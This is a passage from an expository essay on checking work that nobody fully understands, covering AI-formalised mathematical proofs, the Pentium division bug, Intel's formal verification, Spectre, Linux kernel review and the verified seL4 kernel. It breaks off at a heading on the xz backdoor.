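Kevin Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. In his Xena post *FLT* (2026), he reported that he had compiled Anthropic's code and that it passed a further check for tampering. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores. But he thought mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from it. He had already been 99.9% sure of the proof, and as far as he could tell, the formal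 version just followed the early literature. Buzzard still has to write a document he promised his funders to help people explore the modern proof.

Formalisation found real mistakes in the classification, but apparently none that mattered in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is probably because number theorists had studied Wiles's argument closely for thirty years, while parts of the classification had very few readers after publication.

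### Correctness without understanding

Philosophers were discussing proofs that nobody could read long before Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning read it through and see that it works. Anyone who accepts it relies on evidence that a machine ran correctly. He concluded that mathematicians now accepted some theorems partly on empirical grounds, as physicists accept the result of an experiment.

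The classification makes this contrast less sharp. People wrote all 15,000 pages, and an expert could survey any one of the papers. But anyone who cited the whole theorem before 2026 was relying on empirical evidence that the authors were competent and the referees careful. That evidence was weaker than it looked, since the referees had missed Walter's mistake. If certainty is all that matters, a proof that Lean has checked is better than one that a hundred people have checked in pieces.

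William Thurston, a Fields medalist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way of doing it. He had learned this from his own career. As a young man he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years most people had left the field. Some assumed he would soon solve its remaining problems, and his papers gave them his results but not the way of thinking that had produced them. Later he spent much more of his time passing on his ideas.

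Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Scholze, made a similar argument about AI in a September 2026 declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but described solving problems as only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because a solution nearly always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will announce results so quickly that nobody does this work.

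A clear example came two months later, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, and when Alpöge asked Claude for a version that people could read, the attempts came to more than 250,000 pages. Quanta Magazine reported in *Transformation* that other mathematicians had compiled the code within hours, although none yet understood the proof. Maksym Radziwill of New York University objected that mathematics is about the question "why?", and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

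On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of a more general statement, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to *How do mathematicians verify a proof?* (Gibbons, 2026), Masullo had worked on the problem for more than a decade. Brian Conrad had been reading the manuscript closely for months, but nobody had finished checking it yet. Masullo understood his proof, while nobody yet understood the one that a computer had checked.

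STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but the video gives reviewers some sign that Hardwig's chain of reliance ends with a person who has the evidence.

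Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he mentions the classification as a proof that no individual could fully absorb even before AI, and notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. He thinks interpreting an AI system's proof may take a community of mathematicians, and that this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding.

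A checked proof does make some of that work easier. People can search it, for example by following Axiom's map from a theorem back to the results it needs. They can also shorten it without much risk, because Lean will reject a new version that no longer proves the theorem. Each volume of the second-generation proof, by contrast, needs its own expert readers. A checked proof can also help with teaching if someone links it to a text written for people. Axiom did this in November, when it formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. According to *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, every Lean declaration links back to its source passage.

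Sometimes people can understand an AI system's proof quickly. In summer 2026 OpenAI released a proof that non-sofic groups, a kind of infinite group, exist. Andreas Thom explained its main ideas to other mathematicians within days, as he describes in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026). But the crucial step used a theory that Thom and Gábor Kun had developed, so he already knew the hardest part.

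Axiom likewise had Lyons and Solomon to consult when Walter's argument failed. Most mathematicians have always used the classification without understanding its proof, but Axiom needed people who understood the proof when it had to repair an argument.

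## Intel's processors: from the Pentium division error to formal proof

Processor designers, like the group theorists, rely on much work that no one person has read. Their mistakes are harder to correct, because customers may own millions of faulty chips by the time anyone notices the problem. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong answers when it divided, and replacing the faulty chips cost the company $475 million. The chip had 3.1 million transistors, and the mistake was in five entries of a table.

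### How the Pentium divided

The hard part of long division is finding each digit of the answer. To divide 4,578 by 1,535, you have to check whether 1,535 goes in two times or three. The Pentium used a method called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who each invented it in the late 1950s. SRT allows negative digits, so the next digit can make up for one that is slightly too high. For example, 29 can come out as 3 tens minus 1. Since a digit only has to be close, the chip can look it up in a table using just the leading bits of the two numbers. The Pentium worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It produced two bits of the answer at each step, while Intel's previous processor, the 486, produced one.

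*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains the division method. Each step starts with the divisor *d* and the amount left to divide, *p*. The chip looks up a digit *q*, subtracts *q* × *d* from *p*, and multiplies the result by 4 to get the next *p*. This works as long as *p* stays between −8/3 and 8/3 of *d*. The limit is 8/3 because an endless run of 2s in base 4 (2 + 2/4 + 2/16 and so on) adds up to 8/3. If *p* goes past the limit, no later digits can make up the difference.

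The table had 2,048 cells, one for each combination of seven bits of *p* and four bits of *d*. Many cells were for values of *p* that never occur in a division, and the designers filled them with 0. Five cells that a division can reach also held 0 when they should have held 2.

Intel blamed a script that had left out entries when it copied the table into the circuit. Ken Shirriff doubts this in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). He examined the transistors of a faulty Pentium under a microscope and found that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them in cells that no division reaches. The gaps follow a boundary line drawn in the wrong place. The chip used a fast adder that could slightly underestimate *p*, so the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8. Shirriff thinks they also lowered one that they should have left alone. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had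 suspected the same thing without seeing the circuit.

### A division that goes wrong

The best-known example is 4195835 / 3145727. The correct answer is 1.33382045, but the Pentium gave 1.33373907. The chip first scales both numbers by powers of 2 so that they lie between 1 and 2, which makes *p* 1.0004 and *d* just under 1.5. Edelman's rule then gives these steps:

| Step | *p* | Digit |
|---|---|---|
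| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 2 (the Pentium used 0) |

At step 9, *p* was 2.63 times *d*, so the digit should have been 2. The faulty cell held 0, so the chip subtracted nothing and multiplied *p*, which was 3.9427, by 4 to get 15.77. The register for *p* only covers −8 to 8, and larger numbers wrap around, so 15.77 became 15.77 − 16, or −0.23. The chip used this wrong remainder for the rest of the division, but made no further errors.

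Losing 16 after the multiplication is the same as losing 4 before it. A loss of 4 at step 9 changes the answer by 4 / 1.5 / 4<sup>8</sup>, or 0.0000407. Undoing the scaling doubles this to 0.0000814, which is the difference between the two answers above. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3145727 gives 256 less than 4195835.

Edelman proved that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, as happens between steps 8 and 9, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at a particular place in its binary form. About one random division in 9 billion goes wrong.

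### How Nicely found it

Thomas Nicely of Lynchburg College in Virginia was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. He also had the computers count primes so that he could check their results against published totals. On 13 June 1994 one of the counts came out wrong, as he recalls in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011).

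Nicely spent the summer searching his 3,000 lines of code and discovered that his compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, made mistakes under certain settings. He thought this was the cause of the problem, but in October the sums from his Pentium and from a 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He narrowed the range until he had a single pair of primes and found that the Pentium got 1 / 824633702441 wrong.

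He then checked for other causes. The error also appeared in a different programming language and in a spreadsheet, which ruled out the compiler. It appeared on a colleague's Pentium, which had another manufacturer's motherboard, but not on a 486 with the same kind of data bus. It disappeared when he switched off the part of the Pentium that handles fractions. On 22 October he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, and found the same error. After getting no useful answer from Intel's technical support, he emailed a dozen journalists and programmers.

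Nicely did all this without knowing how the Pentium divided. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits for another company, worked that out from a list of about two dozen numbers whose reciprocals the chip got wrong. His model explained the errors on the list and predicted a much larger one in 4195835 / 3145727. Coe did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop to try the division, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*. Pratt compares the bug to a particle accelerator, because the errors exposed details of the circuit that outsiders could not otherwise see. The errors revealed much less about the parts of the table that worked. Often two digits are equally valid, and Edelman points out that the chip's answers could not reveal which one it used in columns without a bad cell.

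Intel had already found the bug in its own tests that summer and quietly corrected newer chips. It estimated that a typical user would see an error once every 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM, which made a competing processor, calculated that some customers could run into an error every few days, and stopped shipping Pentium computers in December. A week later, Intel agreed to replace the chips for any customer. Nicely thought Intel's estimate was closer to the truth than IBM's, and Shirriff knows of nobody else who noticed the error in ordinary use.

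The estimates differed so much because they depended on which numbers people divide. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them by one another. About one in 400 of these divisions was wrong by at least one part in a million.

### Why testing is not enough

At a billion tests a second, testing a circuit on every pair of 32-bit numbers would take centuries. There are 2<sup>128</sup> pairs of 64-bit numbers, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and testing them all would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe.

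Engineers therefore have to choose which cases to test, and Pratt thinks the Pentium bug shows how that can go wrong. Even a careful tester who tries to use every cell of the table at least once will skip the cells that the designers believe a division can never reach. Random tests don't depend on that belief, but they would need billions of divisions to hit a bad cell. Edelman mentions a better approach by the mathematician William Kahan, whose test program concentrates on numbers near the boundaries of the table.

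Pratt also warns against proofs that people check by hand, because they make everyone feel safe enough to skip a stricter check. Robert Colwell, who designed Intel's next processor, later wrote that this happened with the Pentium. By his account, its engineers had a faulty proof that they could shrink the table, and the testers trusted the engineers. Shirriff does not believe the story, partly because Colwell says the table came from the 486, which had no such table.

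### One processor, several descriptions

Engineers divide the work by describing the same processor at several levels. An instruction that adds two numbers looks different at each one:

- The **instruction set** tells programmers that the instruction adds the contents of two registers (small stores inside the processor) and puts the result in one of them.
- The **register-transfer code** looks like a computer program. It specifies what every register will hold after the next tick of the chip's clock.
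- The **gates** are simple circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR. An adder for 64-bit numbers needs several hundred.
- The **layout** is a drawing of the silicon and metal shapes that the factory will print.

Each level is an interface for the people who work above it. A programmer can add two numbers without knowing which gates perform the addition, and an engineer can write register-transfer code without drawing transistors.

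This is only safe if the descriptions agree, and equivalence checking can prove that two of them do. Suppose an adder has to carry a 1 whenever at least two of the bits *a*, *b* and *c* are 1. A designer might write this as "(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*) or (*b* and *c*)", which takes five two-input gates. The software that turns the code into gates might instead produce "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and (*a* or *b*))", which takes four. The checking tool connects both versions to the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 if their results differ. It then tries to prove that this gate can never output 1.

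Here the tool could try all eight inputs. For larger circuits it analyzes the logic instead. Both descriptions usually have the same registers, so the tool can match these up and compare the logic between them one piece at a time, and no single proof has to cover the whole chip. Engineers make a similar comparison at the lowest level, using software that extracts the transistors from the layout and checks them against the circuit diagram.

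Equivalence checking finds mistakes in translation. If Intel's account of the Pentium is right, comparing the intended table with the circuit should have revealed the missing entries. But a circuit that copied the table perfectly would have passed the check even if, as Shirriff argues, the intended table was already wrong.

### Testing a chip that does not exist yet

Engineers check the register-transfer code itself mostly by simulating it. They cannot write enough tests by hand, so they use constrained random simulation. A program generates random instructions within the rules of the instruction set, with a bias towards awkward cases such as very large numbers or two requests that arrive together. The engineers compare the results with a reference model, a simpler program that computes what the chip should do.

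They also write assertions into the code, such as "these two units never write to the same register at the same time". A wrong value may take thousands of clock ticks to affect a result, but an assertion can stop the simulation at the moment something goes wrong.

Engineers measure the coverage of their tests by listing situations they consider interesting, such as a division that starts while another is still running, and counting how many have occurred in simulation. They hope that random tests that reach all of these will also reach most of the situations nobody listed. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues) calls this method very powerful in practice. But 100% coverage means only that the tests have reached every situation the engineers thought to list.

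Simulation is also extremely slow. A simulation of the whole Core i7, which Intel launched in 2008, ran at two or three clock ticks a second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. Kaivola and colleagues estimate that all of Intel's simulation before manufacture, on a large farm of servers, added up to a few minutes of one chip's running time. Engineers partly address this with emulation, in which they load the design into reprogrammable hardware. The hardware runs the design fast enough to start an operating system, but engineers can see less of what is happening inside.

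### Proof instead of tests

Formal verification uses a mathematical argument to cover every permitted input. One method is symbolic simulation, in which engineers feed a circuit letters instead of 0s and 1s. If a one-bit adder receives the inputs *a* and *b*, its carry output is the formula "*a* and *b*". That single run covers all four possible inputs, and one run of a 64-bit adder with 128 letters covers all 2<sup>128</sup> pairs. The software then checks whether the formulas match the specification.

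The formulas can become too large to store, particularly for multiplication and division, so people have to split those problems up. For the Pentium's method of division, the natural approach is to prove that if *p* is between −8/3 and 8/3 times *d* before a step, it is still in that range afterwards. If that holds for every *p* and *d*, it holds for any number of steps. On the faulty Pentium the proof would fail, because using 0 instead of 2 makes the next *p* more than 10 times *d* in the example above. Edelman reports that the computer scientist Randal Bryant developed an automatic check of this kind for division tables.

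A statement that remains true from one step to the next is called an invariant, and engineers also need invariants for circuits with memory. Model checking can verify such circuits. For instance, a control circuit might decide which of two units can use a shared connection. The model checker starts from the circuit's initial state and works out every state the circuit could reach. It either confirms that the two units never have permission at the same time or produces a sequence of steps that leads to both having it. A circuit with *n* one-bit registers can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> states, so model checkers need clever ways to represent them, and large designs are often still difficult to check.

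Engineers use theorem provers for problems that automatic tools can't solve. A person breaks the argument into steps and a machine checks them, as Lean does for mathematics. Intel used a theorem prover to check that the separate pieces of a proof together established the full result. *Microcode Verification* describes a similar project that used a prover called ACL2 to connect proofs about a commercial processor's hardware to proofs about its microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out complicated instructions.

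### The Core i7

After the Pentium, Intel formally verified the arithmetic circuits of most of its processors, but usually in addition to full testing. Proof therefore seemed hardly worth the effort, because the tests had already found most of the bugs. For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues used proof as the main check on the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out calculations. Engineers still simulated the cluster early in the project, and later as part of the whole chip, but they dropped coverage-driven testing of it entirely.

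The cluster carried out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the chip breaks each instruction. For each one, the team wrote a specification and proved that, under stated assumptions, the circuit's result matched it for all inputs. Intel's two-volume description of its instructions helped, but many of the internal operations had little documentation. Most proofs needed only direct symbolic simulation. The circuits that controlled the calculations were harder to verify and required an invariant with about 800 parts. It was so long mainly because the chip switched off the clock in idle areas to save power, so engineers had to prove facts that would otherwise have followed automatically.

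Five to eight people worked on the project at any time, a team similar in size to an ordinary testing team or perhaps slightly larger, for a total of about 20 person-years. They reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week, so they caught most new mistakes within a day. They also turned each assumption about the rest of the chip into an automatic check that ran during whole-chip simulations. Many assumptions turned out to need correcting. In Hardwig's terms, these checks tested the step at which someone combines what different people know.

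Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, fewer than for any other cluster, and whole-chip testing caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute two of the five to proofs the team had not finished in time and the other three to wrong specifications. One specification kept an earlier processor's rule that the designers had meant to change. Another described a protocol between the execution and memory clusters. The circuit followed the protocol correctly, but the protocol produced the wrong kind of error message for some memory accesses. None of the five bugs resulted from the software accepting a false proof.

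Intel's engineers were reporting on their own work, and no second team worked on the same design for comparison. The execution cluster was also a favourable choice because it has clear inputs and outputs, and the team could reuse tools and proofs from several earlier processors. Kaivola and colleagues accept that the approach needs the right circumstances.

Intel kept using formal proof, at least for this part of the chip. *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022) reports that symbolic simulation has been the main method of formal verification for Intel's execution engines for over twenty years. Across the industry, engineers generally combine proof with simulation and emulation, because few large designs are as easy to specify as an adder.

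### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers announced two weaknesses, Spectre and Meltdown, that let one program read another's secret data even though the processors computed every result correctly. Spectre affected every modern processor and, as McLellan writes in *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (2019), had been "hiding in plain view for 20 years".

Both depend on speculative execution. A processor often reaches a choice in a program before it has the data that determines which path to take. To avoid waiting, it predicts the path and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it throws away the results and goes back. But the discarded work can leave a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

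Suppose a program checks that an index lies inside a list before it reads the list. An attacker supplies valid indexes until the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed, then supplies an invalid one that points to a secret. The processor reads the secret before the check finishes. If the secret is the number 83, the next instruction might load block 83 of some shared memory. The check then fails and the processor discards the results, but block 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each block, and the fast one reveals the secret. Meltdown worked similarly, but used the short delay before certain processors acted on a forbidden read.

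The instruction set specifies what registers and memory should contain after each instruction, but not how long a read should take or what the cache should hold. Even a correct proof that a processor meets this specification would therefore not have prevented Spectre, which leaks data through cache timing. Measuring test coverage would not have revealed the leak either, unless someone had already listed it as a case to test.

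Once people knew what to look for, they could use existing tools to find it. In symbolic simulation each input has a name, so engineers can follow a secret value through the circuit and see where it comes out. Intel's engineers describe this method in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), and conference slides by Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) report that it found previously unknown potential leaks in the execution cluster.

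### How often the first chip works

The longest-running data on chip verification come from a survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells verification software. It asks engineers whether the first version of their chip to be manufactured was good enough to go into production, which is called first-silicon success. The share who said yes was 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that it had fallen to 5%, from 14.4% in 2024.

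The decline is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Until 2022 the organisers recruited people from industry mailing lists, and since 2024 they have used a commercial supplier of survey participants. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore warns against comparing exact figures across that change. The 2026 survey had 320 participants who worked on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* acknowledges that an unusually large share of participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

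According to Kaivola and colleagues, the first chips made from an Intel design could typically start an operating system and run some programs, so the figure does not mean that 95% of first chips are useless. They report that the designs usually needed another 9 to 12 months of work after engineers sent them to the factory.

Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, does not think it identifies a single cause of the decline. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports an especially steep decline among car makers and cloud companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* puts more weight on interactions between hardware, built-in software, power and security. Separate teams may check these areas and find nothing wrong, but the finished product can still fail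 because two teams made incompatible assumptions that neither wrote down. The Core i7's faulty protocol was a small example.

AI tools are now common in this work, though it is hard to tell how much they have improved the chips. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the same survey reported using AI beyond trial projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their verification work. The survey also counts older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI. People use the tools mainly to trace failures to their causes, write tests and analyse coverage. Tracing failures is an obvious place to start, since SemiWiki reported that debugging took up 47% of verification time in an earlier edition of the survey. Participants say that AI makes them more productive, but many have trouble connecting it to their existing tools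 or trusting its output.

How much an engineer needs to trust an AI tool depends on the task. If the tool suggests a false invariant, the proof will fail and the engineer will lose some time. If it writes an incomplete specification, every proof may succeed, and only someone who knows what the chip is supposed to do is likely to notice the omission.

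## The Linux kernel and seL4: working on code nobody has read in full

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and every Android phone. It shares the processor and memory among programs and controls devices such as disks and network cards. Intel's engineers had a manual that described what their chip should do, but the Linux kernel has no complete specification, and its developers change it about 300 times a day.

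The Linux kernel's source files had 41.6 million lines on 1 November 2026, just before the first test version of Linux 7.4, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). About 31.4 million of these were code, and the rest were comments or blank. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need about 90 working years to read the code. They would also fall further behind every year, because a new version comes out every nine or ten weeks and adds about 400,000 lines on average, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. More than half of the code is drivers, each of which operates a particular kind of device, and any one computer needs only a few of them.

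Linux 7.3, released on 18 October, contained 18,765 changes by 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026), from February, lists 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers for that version. AI tools explain part of the increase. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the networking patches for the next version were minor fixes and cleanups that seemed to come from AI. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and still has the final say over what goes in, thinks AI may not be the only reason that 7.4 is even busier. Rudra (2026) notes in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* that people also expect 7.4 to receive long-term support, which gives them a reason to get their work in now.

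### Hiding decisions

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas explained how to divide a program so that people can work on one part without knowing the others. His example in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* is a program that indexes titles. It moves the first word of each title to the end, repeats this until every word has been first, and sorts the results alphabetically. "The Selfish Gene" also appears as "Selfish Gene The" and "Gene The Selfish".

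The obvious design has separate modules for reading the titles, rotating the words, sorting, and printing. These modules all depend on how the computer stores the titles in memory, so a programmer who changes the storage has to rewrite nearly all of them. Parnas proposed starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and having each module hide one of them from the others, an approach programmers call information hiding. One module stores the titles, and the others call it to get, say, the third word of the fifth title. A programmer can then change the storage by rewriting that module alone.

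Linux uses the same idea for files. A program asks the kernel to read a file in the same way whether the disk uses ext4 or Btrfs, two file systems that arrange data very differently. Each file system gives the kernel a table of its own functions for opening, reading and writing files, and the rest of the kernel calls them through that table. Someone can therefore write a new file system without reading the networking code or the other file systems.

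This protection is weaker than Lean's, because Linux is written mostly in C and all its parts share memory. A buggy driver can overwrite the file system's data, and the crash may happen much later, in correct code.

### Whom to ask

A text file called MAINTAINERS lists each part of the kernel with the people responsible for it, the mailing list where they discuss it and the source files it covers. A contributor can run a small script on a proposed change to find out who should see it. Newcomers can therefore look up who knows what, which Wegner's couples kept in their heads.

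The contributor sends the change to those people and explains what it does and why. Others on the list may object or ask for a new version. If the maintainer accepts the change, it goes into a collection of changes for that part of the kernel. Torvalds merges these collections during the two weeks after each release, and about seven weeks of testing and fixes follow. He can't examine every line, so he relies largely on maintainers who have earned trust over years.

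Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, records who wrote each change, who approved it and the author's explanation. Someone puzzled by a line of code can look up the change that introduced it, and often the emails in which people argued about that change.

Reviewers are harder to find than authors. About 700 people join discussions on the networking list during each release, according to *More development statistics*, but far fewer can judge a difficult change. *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (Kicinski, 2026) publishes a score comparing how much people review with how much they submit. By Linux 7.3, Kicinski described the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". They use several AI models to help with reviews, but Kicinski warned that these "can only do so much".

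### Finding faults without understanding the code

Reviewers miss bugs, so automated tools also test the kernel continuously. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it fails. Google's syzbot fuzzes Linux by making random sequences of requests to the kernel, such as opening a file, changing its size and closing it twice. When a sequence reaches code that earlier ones did not, syzbot keeps it and tries variations. Extra checks in the test kernel detect errors such as using memory the kernel has already released. Syzbot then emails the developers a report, often with a short program that reproduces the failure.

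Fuzzing doesn't need a specification of what each request should do, because no ordinary program should be able to crash the kernel. But it can easily miss a wrong result that doesn't cause a crash, and it can't rule out further crashes.

Once someone can reproduce a fault, they can use bisection to find the change that caused it. Suppose a laptop wakes from sleep under one version of Linux but not under the next, which adds 14,000 changes. The user uses Git to get a version about halfway between the two, installs it, and closes and opens the lid. If the laptop wakes, one of the later 7,000 changes caused the fault, and if it doesn't, one of the earlier 7,000 did. Each further test cuts the remaining changes about in half, so 14 tests are enough to find the one responsible.

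Each extra test doubles the number of changes the user can search, so fourteen tests are enough for 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384 changes. The 18,765 changes in Linux 7.3 need 15 tests, and a million would need only 20. The user doesn't have to know how sleep works or read any of the other 13,999 changes.

Bisection depends on how developers write their changes. Linux developers have to split their work into small steps, and the kernel should build and run after every one. Otherwise Git might land on a halfway point that doesn't start, or the search might end at a change too large to be informative.

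The test also has to be reliable. If a faulty version fails only half the time, a single successful test proves little. The user would need to see ten successes in a row to reduce the chance of mistaking a faulty version for a good one to about one in a thousand, and that mistake would send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. Even a correct search can end at a harmless change that exposed an older mistake. Bisection can find which change made this laptop stop waking, but somebody who knows the code usually still has to work out why.

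### seL4

A team in Sydney took the opposite approach and made a kernel small enough to prove correct. In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and their colleagues announced a proof for seL4, which had about 8,700 lines of C. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only what no other program can safely do, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, so a faulty driver can't overwrite the kernel's data.

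The team described seL4 at three levels: an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does, an executable specification that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code itself. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows. For example, the abstract specification allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, and the code always chooses a ready program with the highest priority, which is one of the allowed choices.

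The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or half a working day for each line of C. Nearly half of that time went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

Heiser (2026) calls seL4 "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)". The developers publish these assumptions. They include that:

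- the processor behaves as its manual describes
- the short sections in assembly language, which people write for one kind of processor, are correct
- the code that starts the kernel sets it up properly
- devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel

The team originally had to trust the compiler too. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes how they later extended the proof to the compiled machine code for some processors. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) finished proving that seL4 on 64-bit ARM processors prevents a program from learning information without permission. That proof does not cover leaks through timing, such as Spectre.

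### Why nobody has proved Linux correct

At half a day per line, proving Linux would take about 72,000 person-years. This crude estimate is probably too low, even using the same methods, because the seL4 team wrote their code with the proof in mind. They avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, including the tables of functions that Linux uses for its file systems. Their proof also covered a kernel running on one processor core, whereas Linux runs on many at once, and each can change data that another is using.

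Somebody would also have to write the specification, but for many drivers, the most complete description of what the device requires is the driver itself. The proof would then have to keep up with 300 changes to the kernel a day.

Few organisations have had reason to pay for even a small part of this. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, and argues that for most systems bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. The cost of bugs also often falls on users rather than developers.

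AI is making the proofs much easier to produce. In February 2026, a small model trained for the task could prove about half of 660 important theorems from seL4 (*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, 2026). By September, a team using many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had verified xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) puts that proof, which also handles several processor cores, at 1.6 million lines. The specifications of individual functions need less scrutiny than one might expect, because the proof of the whole kernel fails if two of them conflict.

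Agents have also verified software that people already use. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports more than three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes proofs for 123 widely used libraries. These proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). While writing them, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, even though a Google project continuously fuzzes the libraries. The proofs establish particular security properties, which is much less than proving that a library does everything it should.

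Proofs written by AI still have gaps wherever the specification has them, as Intel's proofs did. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had an agent write and verify 77,700 lines of security software. In one program, the agent swapped two fields when calculating an encryption key. All the proofs succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake was discovered only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the difficult part is now deciding what to prove. Their company sells help with this, but Philipp's experience supports their conclusion.

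Vaughan (2026), summarising Philipp's paper in a blog post, estimates that supervising the agent costs 20 to 40 times less than verifying the software by hand. The same saving would reduce the estimate for Linux to between 1,800 and 3,600 person-years. A large company could fund that, but Linux would still lack a specification. It may be more practical to prove limited properties of the most exposed parts, or to move drivers out of the kernel as seL4 does.

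### Naur's objection

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur would have doubted that any of these records is enough. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the "theory" in the programmers' minds is what matters, and that a program's text and documentation are by-products. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world and why each part is as it is, and can see how best to change it when people need something new.

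Naur's main example was a compiler. The group that wrote it gave a second group the code, full documentation and personal advice to help them extend it for a slightly different language. The second group's designs often ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have spoiled its structure. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives that fitted. Some years later, after other programmers had taken over the compiler without the first group's help, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that many kinds of additions had made it useless.

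Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. A new team cannot recover the theory from documents alone, and would often do better to write a new program.

Linux maintainers seem to have theories of this kind. They reject changes that work but don't fit, and replacing a maintainer can take years. But no one has a theory of the whole kernel, and hundreds of newcomers make useful changes to each version knowing very little of it. Naur's argument is strongest for changes that affect the design. Somebody using bisection can find a fault without any theory, and seL4's proof can show a newcomer that a change has broken something the authors relied on. Neither method would have shown the second group that the compiler already had what they needed.

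### The xz backdoor

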